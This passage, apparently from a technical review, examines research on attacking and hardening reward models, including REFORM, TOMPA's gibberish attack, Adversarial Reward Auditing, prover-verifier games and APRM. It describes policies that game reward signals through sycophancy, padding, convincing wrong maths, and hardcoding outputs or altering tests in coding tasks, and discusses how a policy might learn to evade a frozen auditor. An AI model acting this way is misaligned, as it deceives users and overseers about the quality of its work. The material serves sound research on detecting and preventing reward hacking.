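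Some of the published scores suggest that retraining may have replaced one error with another. The paper gives two scores for each edited response, and the second column, although headed "Rejected Reward", appears to come from the retrained model. One test response answers a request for help with a cyberattack, and the edited version repeats words such as "malware" over and over:

| Response | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
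|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 3.28 | 3.39 |
| Chosen response with harmful words repeated | −8.38 | 8.75 |
| Rejected response | 2.08 | 2.84 |

The original reward model scored the repetitive version far too low. The retrained model ranks it above the rejected response, which counts as a success in the robustness test, but also scores it more than five points above the clean version, which the test does not penalise. It also scores a very long-winded edit of another response above the unedited version, though by a smaller margin (4.53 against 3.81). Two examples do not show how common this is, but it is plausible because the training data includes many garbled responses marked as chosen.

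Pathmanathan and Huang consider a related objection, that a policy might learn to write garbled text if the new reward model tolerates it. They reply that the policy stays close to text the starting model would write, either because of the KL penalty or because the starting model generates the candidates in best-of-n sampling. That helps only if the starting model hardly ever produces garbled text and the penalty is strong enough. By the formula for the optimal policy in the first section, with β = 1, a garbled response that scores 5.4 points higher than its clean version becomes more than 200 times as likely relative to that version as it was under the starting model.

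### Policies trained with the new reward model

The policy experiments applied best-of-n sampling (n = 16), PPO and DPO to a Mistral 7B model. For DPO, the starting model generated two responses to each prompt, and the reward model's scores determined which was preferred.

With the REFORM reward model, all three methods gave responses that Gemini judged slightly less harmful on BeaverTails, with similar readability. After PPO, the policy's responses were slightly more varied in wording but slightly less varied in meaning. After DPO, they were slightly less varied in both. Best-of-n sampling and DPO also produced less harmful responses when the reward model was Qwen 2.5 14B and the policy was still Mistral 7B.

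Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the improvement to removing spurious correlations, and their examples support this. The original reward model gave −19.6 to a factual description of crack cocaine and −11.2 to sensible advice for an environmental regulator facing an ethical dilemma, apparently because of the subject matter. The retrained model gave them 6.1 and 9.0, but still gave −4.75 to instructions for robbing a petrol station. Correcting such errors matters for DPO because the original reward model would have labelled some good responses as rejected.

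But the measure of success was the harmfulness rating, on which a complete refusal gets the best possible score. A policy that refused more often would score better even if it became less useful. That is a real possibility here, since several of the published training pairs reward refusals. The experiments did not measure helpfulness separately.

REFORM's experiments also optimised only weakly against the reward model. Best-of-n sampling used only 16 responses, compared with 1,000 or more in the studies by Gao and colleagues, and the PPO runs stopped early. REFORM's policies were therefore about as good as those from ordinary training, or a little safer, when training ended. The experiments did not test whether policies stayed good for longer under continued training, which was Adv-RM's main benefit.

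### TOMPA: when the response is certain to be bad

TOMPA, the attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, also uses only the target's score. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to get high scores, and the attack is designed to turn its output into text that is not natural language. Any response the target scores highly is therefore gibberish, so no second reward model or trained generator is needed to confirm that it is bad.

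The attack worked on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. In the more effective of two variants, the gibberish had a mean score of +43.78, compared with +17.48 for answers from GPT-5. A response counted as a success if it scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and all 800 did. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never succeeded, so the attacker had to find particular patterns to get high scores. A second reward model, based on Qwen3 8B, was also vulnerable, with success rates of 93% and 98% for the two variants.

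If a developer retrained the reward model on these responses, the labels would be almost perfect, and the errors they correct are enormous. Their value as training data is less certain, because the reward model could learn to reject them by detecting that a text isn't language, which would leave its scores for flattery, padding and confident mistakes unchanged. A policy that starts from an ordinary language model and has a KL penalty is also very unlikely to write such text. The examples might help more in long training runs without a KL penalty, or where someone can submit arbitrary text to be scored, although a simple filter for unnatural text might work as well. TOMPA leaves adversarial training on its output to future work, so nobody yet knows whether it would make a reward model more robust to other kinds of error as well as to gibberish.

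## Adversarial Reward Auditing: a Hacker and an Auditor

Adv-RM and REFORM use an attacker's responses to retrain the reward model. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), by Beigi and colleagues, instead keeps the reward model unchanged and trains a small second network to detect undeserved high scores. When this network flags a response, ARA reduces the policy's reward.

Beigi and colleagues call the attacker the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. They first train the two against each other, then set the Hacker aside and use the Auditor in an otherwise ordinary RLHF run.

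### The Hacker's objective

The Auditor's input is the 4,096 activations in the reward model's last layer before the score. It uses them to estimate the probability A that the response is genuine. The Auditor has 25 to 50 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the language models in the experiments.

The Hacker begins as a copy of the starting model and trains with PPO to maximise

average of r(x, y) + λ × log A(x, y) − β × KL(Hacker ‖ starting model)

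The middle term is zero when the Auditor has full confidence that a response is genuine, and it falls steeply as that confidence drops. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the Hacker loses 0.11 points at a confidence of 0.8, 0.80 at 0.2 and 2.30 at 0.01. The KL penalty keeps the text plausible, which rules out gibberish like TOMPA's.

This objective does not reward the Hacker for writing badly, so an excellent answer would also get a high score from the reward model and high confidence from the Auditor. Adv-RM's attacker, by contrast, earns most of its reward from the second reward model's low score. Beigi and colleagues found that 71% of the Hacker's output proved to be exploits with ARA's objective. The share fell to 44% when they trained the Hacker on the reward multiplied by the Auditor's confidence, because the Hacker shifted towards ordinary good answers. Even with the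 better objective, more than a quarter of the output was not confirmed as exploits, so ARA needs a separate way to decide which of the Hacker's responses are bad.

### Labelling exploits by their direction

The Auditor trains on examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are chosen responses from the human preference data that also pass a ground-truth measure for the task. Adv-RM and REFORM do not use such a measure.

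The exploits come from the Hacker, after a filter that compares each response with the human preference pair for the same prompt. Write h for the reward model's activations on a response. The direction from h(rejected) to h(chosen) is the local preference direction, and the filter computes three quantities:

- C is the cosine of the angle between the local preference direction and the direction from h(rejected) to h(Hacker's response). It is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.
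- G = (r(Hacker's response) − r(chosen)) / |r(chosen) − r(rejected)|, or zero if the Hacker's response scores below the chosen one.
- S = (1 − C) × G, the filter's final score.

A response gets a high S only if it beats the chosen response in a different way from the one the annotator preferred.

Suppose that the activations consisted of just two numbers, the first rising with useful advice and the second with praise for the user, and that the reward model's score was 1 plus their sum. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the Hacker writes two responses:

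| Response | Activations | Score | C | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected: a vague answer | (0, 0) | 1 | | | |
| Chosen: a clear answer | (2, 0) | 3 | | | |
| Hacker: excellent advice with a little praise | (4.8, 1.4) | 7.2 | 0.96 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Hacker: thin advice with heavy praise | (1.4, 4.8) | 7.2 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 1.51 |

The Hacker's two responses have the same score and therefore the same G. Only the response whose score came from praise has a high S, and it becomes a training example of an exploit.

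The filter's reliability depends on the preference pair. If the annotator had chosen a reply that differed from the rejected one only in praising the user, with activations of (0, 2), the preference direction would point towards praise. The two values of S would then swap, and the Auditor would learn to classify the excellent advice as the exploit. The same problem arises with length wherever the annotator chose the longer answer. A response that pushes an annotator's bias further has a C of 1 and an S of zero, however high its score. The ground-truth measure does not prevent this, because it applies to the genuine examples and not to the Hacker's responses.

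Good responses can also have a low C. Beigi and colleagues took the idea of a preference direction from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025). In that paper, Luo, Yang and colleagues analysed the differences in activations between chosen and rejected responses over 550,000 pairs and found many separate directions for different qualities. In one reward model, a single direction identified the more humorous response with 96% accuracy, compared with 69% for a conventionally trained score, while another direction was best for storytelling. A single pair shows only the qualities in which its two responses differ. If the Hacker's response is better in some other respect, C is near zero, so a good answer looks like an exploit.

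The denominator also distorts G. When the reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses almost equally, an adversarial response that scores only slightly above the chosen one gets a large G. Prompts with such close scores will therefore supply a disproportionate share of the exploits.

### Keeping the two sides in balance

If the Auditor improves too fast, it rejects everything and the Hacker gets no useful signal. If it improves too slowly, it misses new exploits. For the first 200 steps, Beigi and colleagues update the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates. After that, they update the Auditor only when its average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses exceeds 0.5, which means the Hacker is evading detection.

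They also keep a replay buffer of up to 1,000 earlier responses so that the Auditor does not forget old exploits. A response enters the buffer if it has a high S and the Auditor still classifies it as genuine, and it leaves once the Auditor can easily detect it. Ma and colleagues mixed older pairs into their discriminator's batches for the same purpose. With a buffer of only 250 responses, the final policy's sycophancy rate was 40.7% instead of 36.4%.

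### How well the Auditor detects exploits

Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 known exploits, all of which the reward model scored above 0.85. The reward model's average scores for the two groups differed by 0.02. GPT-4 rated how likely each response was to be genuine, and its averages differed by 0.44. In the first version of the paper, the Auditor's average confidence was 0.82 for genuine responses and 0.19 for exploits, a difference of 0.63. The difference was 0.68 in the revised version.

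The reward model did poorly because the responses were selected for their high scores. Comparing the Auditor with GPT-4 is more informative, although only the Auditor was trained on these exploits.

The Auditor may have scored well partly by recognising where a response came from. The 500 genuine responses came from the same validated preference data as the genuine examples in its training, and the exploits did not. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both kinds of training example from the same distribution to discourage shortcuts, but the responses could still differ in writing style. An Auditor that detected only the source could still reduce reward hacking, because it would push the policy to write like the preferred responses, much as the discriminator of Damani and colleagues did. A test on good and bad responses from the same policy would separate the ability to detect exploits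 from the ability to recognise the source.

Another measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that the Auditor gives a randomly chosen genuine response a higher confidence than a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. The Auditor reached 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code, an average of 0.82.

Beigi and colleagues then varied how they chose the exploits for training. When they used only excess reward G and ignored direction, the AUC was 0.78. Most of the Auditor's ability therefore comes from treating the Hacker's highest-scoring responses as exploits, which is usually correct because about 70% of all its responses are. Adding the direction raised the AUC to 0.82, a useful gain but smaller than the geometric argument's prominence in the method suggests. Removing the contrastive term from the training loss had a slightly larger effect, lowering the average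 AUC to 0.76. This term supplements ordinary classification by pulling examples of the same kind together in the Auditor's internal representation.

### Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's confidence

During RLHF, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and replace the reward with

r(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ

The exponent γ was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. With γ = 2 and the average values from the first version's detection test, a genuine response's score falls from 0.91 to 0.91 × 0.82² = 0.61, while an exploit's falls from 0.89 to 0.89 × 0.19² = 0.03. Raising γ from zero to these settings reduced hacking and made the policies more useful, which suggests that genuine improvements replaced exploits in their responses.

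Multiplying a score by the Auditor's confidence penalises a response only if the score is positive. If a response scores −2 and the Auditor's confidence is 0.1, the new reward is −0.2, which is higher than the original score. Adding a constant to every score, which is harmless in ordinary RLHF, therefore changes which responses ARA favours. The scores in the detection test lie between 0 and 1, so Beigi and colleagues probably rescaled them, and anyone who applies the method to another reward model would have to do the same.

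### Results on three kinds of reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues trained policies from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in three settings:

- For sycophancy, they measured how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed.
- For length, they counted the tokens in its responses and compared the responses with reference summaries, using a measure of overlap called ROUGE-L.
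- For code, the policy could see the tests, so it could hardcode the expected outputs or alter the tests instead of solving the problem. GPT-4 judged how often it did so, and hidden tests measured how often its first solution worked.

Their baselines include Adv-RM and a variant of their own called RM-FT, which uses the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model and then runs ordinary RLHF without an Auditor. Lower figures are better in this table:

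| Measure | Model | Starting model | PPO | Adv-RM | RM-FT | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-2-7B | 36.2% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.4% | 66.2% | 46.8% | 41.6% | 35.1% |
| Length in tokens | Llama-2-7B | 148 | 346 | 206 | 191 | 168 |
| Length in tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
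| Length in tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B | 138 | 331 | 193 | 179 | 159 |
| Code gaming | Llama-2-7B | 4.2% | 60.8% | 39.7% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| Code gaming | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code gaming | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 55.2% | 35.1% | 31.4% | 16.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, ARA removed over 90% of the increase that PPO caused in sycophancy and length, and 73% of the increase in code gaming. The policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model.

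A policy can avoid reward hacking by learning very little, so the usefulness of its responses matters as well. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better:

| Method | Helpfulness | ROUGE-L | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 22.8 | 31.6% |
| PPO | 79.2 | 24.1 | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 72.8 | 24.1 | 37.3% |
| RM-FT | 70.4 | 23.8 | 36.8% |
| ARA | 78.6 | 25.0 | 38.4% |

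ARA kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness and did best on the other two measures. It did slightly better on hidden tests with all three models.

### What each step of the comparison isolates

Retraining the reward model on Adv-RM's attacks lowered sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B by 20.0 percentage points and code gaming by 20.5, compared with PPO. This was the largest step for both measures. An outside group thus had success with Adv-RM on faults that its attacker was not known to find. The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues described had much cruder defects.

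RM-FT uses a different source of attacks from Adv-RM, and the two measures fall by another 4.5 and 4.1 points. Beigi and colleagues conclude that their Hacker finds more targeted exploits. But RM-FT was also less helpful than Adv-RM, produced slightly worse summaries and passed slightly fewer hidden tests. A retrained reward model that gave lower scores to more responses of every kind would produce the same pattern, so this comparison is weak evidence that the Hacker's examples are better.

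The most informative comparison is between RM-FT and ARA because both use the Hacker's responses. The main difference is that RM-FT retrains the reward model on them, while ARA uses them to train a detector. ARA reduced sycophancy by 6.7 points and code gaming by 13.9 points relative to RM-FT, and it did better on every measure of usefulness.

One likely reason is that the Auditor had already been corrected over many rounds of evasion. RM-FT's reward model was retrained on responses designed to get past the Auditor, and a policy then searched for new errors in the retrained scores. Repeated attacks on the retrained reward model, as in Adv-RM's second round, might have narrowed the gap. The retraining recipe also matters, since REFORM got poor results from fine-tuning on new pairs alone. Only one version of RM-FT was tested, so a better recipe might do as well as ARA.

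Beigi and colleagues ran all of these baselines themselves. They had an incentive to tune ARA carefully, and they varied seven settings of its first stage alone. Adv-RM also has important settings, including the weight on the second reward model and the number of attack pairs. Random variation is a smaller concern than uneven tuning. The two versions of the paper report different results for ARA on Llama-2-7B, such as 38.4% and 39.1% sycophancy, but these differences are far smaller than ARA's lead over RM-FT.

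### Did shared biases hold Adv-RM back?

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to a known limitation. Its two reward models were trained on the same data, so they share some errors, and its attacker misses those errors.

The experiment does not test this explanation, which would require a version of Adv-RM whose second reward model came from different annotators and a different pretraining run. The choice of second model could noticeably change the result, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' scores for a policy's responses diverged as RLHF went on, and diverged most when the models came from different pretraining runs. A check that needs less compute would be to score the Hacker's flattering responses with Adv-RM's second reward model and count how many it also overrates.

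Indirect evidence comes from another baseline, in which Beigi and colleagues trained policies on the average score of several reward models. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models do not share. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.8%, which reversed about half of the increase that PPO caused. Some of the bias towards flattery was therefore probably not shared, and an Adv-RM attacker could have found it. But helpfulness also fell, from 79.2 to 66.9, so averaging may have made the training less effective in every respect.

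Two other explanations fit the results equally well. First, Adv-RM's objective rewards gross defects far more than subtle ones, so its attacker can end up producing little flattery even when the second model would detect it. Second, Adv-RM mainly delays reward hacking, and Beigi and colleagues trained for far longer than Bukharin and colleagues, whose ordinary RLHF runs peaked within the first hundred steps. In the longer runs, the true quality of PPO's responses began to diverge from the reward after 1,000 steps for code and 4,000 for sycophancy. Step counts from different set-ups are not directly comparable, but a method that delays hacking will look worse the longer the run continues.

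### Transfer between kinds of exploit

A developer cannot train a Hacker for every possible fault, so it matters whether an Auditor can detect exploits it has not seen. Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B in the first version of the paper.

Reward hacking also transferred across tasks. Training a model only on hackable coding problems raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was never rewarded for flattery. The paper calls this model a Hacker, but its rate of code gaming is the same as the plain PPO policy's, so it may have had no Auditor to evade.

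Detection transferred well between sycophancy and length. An Auditor trained on sycophancy had an AUC of 0.77 for length, close to the 0.79 of an Auditor trained on length, and ARA with the sycophancy Auditor cut response length from 347 tokens to 178. The same Auditor's AUC for code gaming was only 0.58, little better than guessing, but using it in ARA still reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%.

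That last reduction may come mostly from a stronger relative KL penalty rather than from detection. If the Auditor's confidence is about 0.5 for every response and γ is 2, the reward shrinks to a quarter of its size while the KL penalty stays the same, which has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty. Plain PPO with a KL penalty reached 48.5% in the same experiment. Training one Auditor on all three kinds of exploit worked much better, with 39.2% sycophancy, 165 tokens and 21.4% code gaming, close to the results of the specialised Auditors.

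### A frozen Auditor in front of a learning policy

Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during RLHF to keep the reward stable. They argue that this is safe because the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and ordinary policy training puts less pressure on it.

The paper's own settings cast some doubt on this. The policy's reward also rises with the Auditor's confidence, so the policy gains from evasion too. If a response scores 0.9 and the Auditor's confidence in it is 0.8, raising that confidence by 0.01 adds about 0.014 to the policy's reward when γ is 2, but only 0.006 to the Hacker's. The pressure on the policy is milder only for responses that the Auditor already distrusts. At a confidence of 0.2, the same increase adds about 0.004 to the policy's reward and 0.025 to the Hacker's. The policy's KL penalty is also half as strong as the Hacker's, although its learning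 rate is halved too.

Good results in a detection test before RLHF do not show that the Auditor will keep working during RLHF. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a training penalty. However, their activation-based monitors read the policy's own activations. ARA's Auditor has the advantage of reading a frozen reward model, whose activations the policy can influence only by writing different text. In the published runs, the reward and the true quality stayed much closer together under ARA than under PPO, but it is unknown whether they would in a much longer run. A developer could guard against the policy learning to evade the Auditor late in training by checking samples of the responses that the Auditor rates least likely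 to be hacks, or by resuming the Auditor's training partway through RLHF.

The dependence on activations also limits who can use ARA. Adv-RM, REFORM and TOMPA need only the target's scores, so they work on a reward model that a company offers as a scoring service, while an Auditor needs access to the network itself. The Auditor must also be retrained whenever a developer retrains the reward model on new human preferences, because the activations change. ARA never corrects the reward model's scores, so anyone who uses the model without its Auditor gets all of the original errors.

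## Attackers where correctness can be checked: prover-verifier games and APRM

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check whether a response is wrong. The schemes described so far lacked such a check. With one, a developer can reward an attacker directly for wrong solutions that a reward model accepts. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2024, a year before Adv-RM, and later groups have applied the idea to single steps of a solution.

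### A sneaky prover and a small verifier

The main aim of *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* was to make solutions easier for people to check, but the training also produced a more robust reward model. Kirchner and colleagues call the model that writes solutions the prover and the reward model the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier was typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

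A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains from its original weights with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its data are correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, written by the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
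2. The prover trains with PPO against the new verifier, on a separate half of the problems.

A program labels every solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds 1 and 3. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover correctly put Shawna's age at 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3 its arithmetic was correct, but it set up the problem incorrectly, multiplying 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna and then 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father.

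The sneaky prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its other attempts at the same problem:

- if v is positive and the answer is wrong, the reward is v
- if v is positive and the answer is right, the reward is −v
- if v is zero or negative, the reward is −1

A wrong solution with a below-average score therefore earns less than a correct one with v = 0.5, so the prover gains from a wrong solution only if it is also convincing.

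Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the sneaky prover the full verifier score for wrong solutions and a flat −2 for correct ones. This worked worse than the original reward, although it seems closer to the goal. The sneaky prover soon gave almost only wrong answers and became convincing more slowly. The two roles also settled into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. With the original reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last.

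The researchers suspect that once the styles diverge, the verifier learns to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. APO's reward model, whose labels record the source of each response, can take the same shortcut. Here the labels were based on correctness, but the shortcut still appeared because nearly all the wrong solutions came from one role.

The robustness tests used new attackers trained to play only the sneaky role. An attack succeeded if 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Another attack simply maximised the verifier's score and succeeded if accuracy fell below 20%. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for 8,000 steps, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

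A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

When the correct answers are known, ordinary over-optimisation can also provide training data. Bukharin and colleagues got few clear failures from an over-optimised policy and had no direct way to identify them. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover to maximise the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy collapsed, then retrained the verifier on the prover's solutions, labelled for correctness. In later rounds the collapse generally took longer, but the verifier became more resistant to sneaky attackers only some of the time.

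The main result came from a study in which 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as the starting model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form.

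There is weaker evidence that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

### Grading each step

These games check only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct. A process reward model, or PRM, estimates whether the latest step in a solution is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Developers use PRMs to choose between possible next steps while a model is solving a problem, and to provide rewards in training.

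Step labels are expensive because annotators need to know the subject. A cheaper method labels a step by whether solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, but a wrong step can still lead to the right answer.

PRMs trained in these ways are easy to fool. *Reward Under Attack* reports 100-token sequences that raised the scores of flawed reasoning above 0.9 on PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen families. One of the policies that reached near-perfect PRM scores solved less than 4% of the maths problems.

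Accepting a wrong step usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. *OC-PRM*, by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, shows this for best-of-n sampling. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and a PRM accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted solutions are then right, and drawing more samples will not raise that share. If the PRM accepted only 5% of the wrong solutions, the share would rise to about 95%. Rejecting good solutions mainly means the model has to draw more samples.

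### APRM's game on one step

Juneja and colleagues train an attacker to produce these accepted errors, using a method they call APRM (adversarially trained process reward models). The attacker rewrites a correct step from a reference solution, the PRM judges the rewritten step, and an automatic "oracle" checks whether the PRM's judgment is right.

Take the step "3x + 5 = 20, so 3x = 15". The attacker might change the conclusion to 3x = 25, which is wrong, or to 15 = 3x, which is still correct:

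| New conclusion | Truth | PRM's verdict | Attacker's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 25 | Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| 3x = 25 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| 15 = 3x | Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| 15 = 3x | Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

If a fraction w of the attacker's rewrites are wrong and the PRM accepts a fraction a of those, the attacker's average reward is

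w × a − (1 − w)

A crude attacker whose rewrites are always wrong but pass only 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.10. A subtler one whose rewrites are wrong 80% of the time, and pass 60% of the time when wrong, averages 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28. If only 60% of its rewrites were wrong, its average would drop to −0.04. Subtler rewrites therefore earn a higher reward only if well over half of them are wrong. ARA's Hacker isn't penalized for good responses, and Adv-RM, which lacks a correctness oracle, has to rely on a second model's score.

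In the published example, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the attacker miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 as 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average, 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

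### How the oracle decides that a step is wrong

The main text describes the oracle as a comparison with the reference step by similarity, by nouns and numbers, and by the order of operations. The appendix gives more detail:

- Filters keep the rewrite close to the original. It must be between half and twice as long, no more than 35% of it may differ by edit distance, and the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings must lie between 0.5 and 0.9.
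- Mathematical checks compare the two steps as symbolic expressions and at test values. Others look for illegal operations such as division by zero, misapplied theorems and inconsistent units.
- Structural checks compare the numbers, names and operators in the two steps and whether each variable keeps its role.

These checks can reject valid rewordings. A common way to compare two equations is to move everything in each to one side and subtract the results. For 3x = 15 and 15 = 3x, that gives (3x − 15) − (15 − 3x) = 6x − 30, which is not zero, so a simple program would treat them as different. It would also reject x = 5, which is correct but skips ahead. Comparing the equations' solutions would avoid these errors, but the appendix describes only the subtraction of symbolic forms.

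Such mistakes matter more than random label noise because the attacker can earn reward from them. If the oracle wrongly marks 15 = 3x as incorrect and the PRM rightly accepts it, the attacker earns +1 and the PRM loses a point. Training then leads the attacker to write more such rewordings and the PRM to reject them. Adv-RM has a similar weakness when its second model underrates good responses.

The oracle can also miss errors. The symbolic and numerical checks cannot detect a misused theorem if the step still reaches the same formula, and the appendix does not explain how a program would recognise the misuse. The finished PRM had trouble with this kind of error. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function was not concave. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter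 attacker was too small to write such errors. Another possible explanation is that the oracle marked them as correct, so the attacker lost a point for each one and learned to avoid them.

It is also unclear how the checks combine. The printed rule appears to require every check to come out positive before a step counts as incorrect, so the step would need a wrong value, an illegal operation, a misused theorem and a unit error all at once. If one positive check were enough, correct steps would also be counted as incorrect, because the comparison of numbers and names comes out positive for any moderately similar step. In the published examples, the later rewrites of the die problem share too little wording with the reference step printed beside them to pass the edit-distance filter, though they may be rewrites of other steps in the solution.

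According to the appendix, the researchers set the thresholds "by validation" and nearby values gave similar results. The appendix does not compare the oracle's labels with human judgements. The closest evidence is that the finished PRM agreed with human annotators more often than the other PRMs did on part of PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. Serious and widespread labelling errors would probably have prevented this result, but the test does not measure the oracle's error rate.

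### Judging a step by finishing the solution

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same game with a different quality check. Its attacker also rewrites a correct step. Another language model then tries to finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

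This check needs no reference for the step itself, so it accepts reworded steps. A solver given 15 = 3x will reach the same answer as before. But the check misses any error from which the solver sometimes recovers, and it can mark a valid step wrong if the solver has trouble finishing from there. If the solver succeeds half the time from such a step, four attempts will all fail about 6% of the time.

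The strict criterion also discards most attacks. Of the initial attacker's rewrites, 21.5% met it, and the share rose to 33.6% after two rounds of training. When Chen and colleagues left the failed rewrites out of the attacker's training data, the share fell to 12.1%. APRM's penalty of −1 for a correct step serves the same purpose as keeping failed rewrites in the data.

SPC replaces the PRM with a critic that writes a short analysis before giving its verdict. The critic first learned from about 21,800 critiques that agreed with human labels, so the method supplements human annotation rather than replacing it. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled steps, the critic's average score rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of the game and to 77.7% after two.

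The second round helped only when the attacker and critic were well matched. The updated attacker fooled the updated critic 13.2% of the time, and adding data from that pairing lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got a better result by pairing the updated attacker with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They suspect that the less balanced pairing caused overfitting. ARA's schedule addresses the same risk by slowing the Auditor's training.

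### What the equilibrium theorems cover

Juneja and colleagues prove that APRM's game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy here is a probability distribution over outputs. Because vocabulary and length are limited, the number of possible outputs is finite, so a standard theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that an 8-billion-parameter network may not be able to represent the equilibrium and that training may not reach it, and they do not claim to have found it.

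Their other main theorem concerns optimistic gradient descent-ascent, or OGDA. Ordinary gradient training can circle around an equilibrium because each player keeps reacting to the other's last move. OGDA corrects for this with the previous gradient:

new position = current position − η × (2 × current gradient − previous gradient)

where η is the learning rate. The theorem states that OGDA converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that a bound on the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

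The theorem holds only if the game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that the players' combined gradients always point back towards the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues derive this from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, which make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, but such concavity does not in general make a game strongly monotone. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise 4xy − x²/2 and the other chooses y to maximise 4xy − y²/2. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own choice, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But at x = y = 1 both gradients equal 3, so both players move further from the equilibrium.

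Convergence therefore also depends on regularisation strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players. APRM gives each regularisation term a coefficient of 0.01, while rewards can be as high as 1, so this condition may well not hold. Even if it does, the theorem applies to the distributions, whereas training adjusts the networks' parameters.

The techniques still helped in practice. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, the full method reached 73.0% accuracy on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. Accuracy was 69.4% without the bonus for varied output and 67.9% without OGDA.

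### Training and solver accuracy

Both players started from Llama-3.1-8B and took turns training, five updates at a time, on problems from the MATH dataset, which includes worked solutions. Half of the PRM's training examples were reference steps and half were attacks by current and earlier versions of the attacker. The earlier attacks stop the PRM from forgetting old errors, as ARA's replay buffer does for its Auditor. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, the strongest competing PRM. ReST-MCTS gets its step labels from a tree search.

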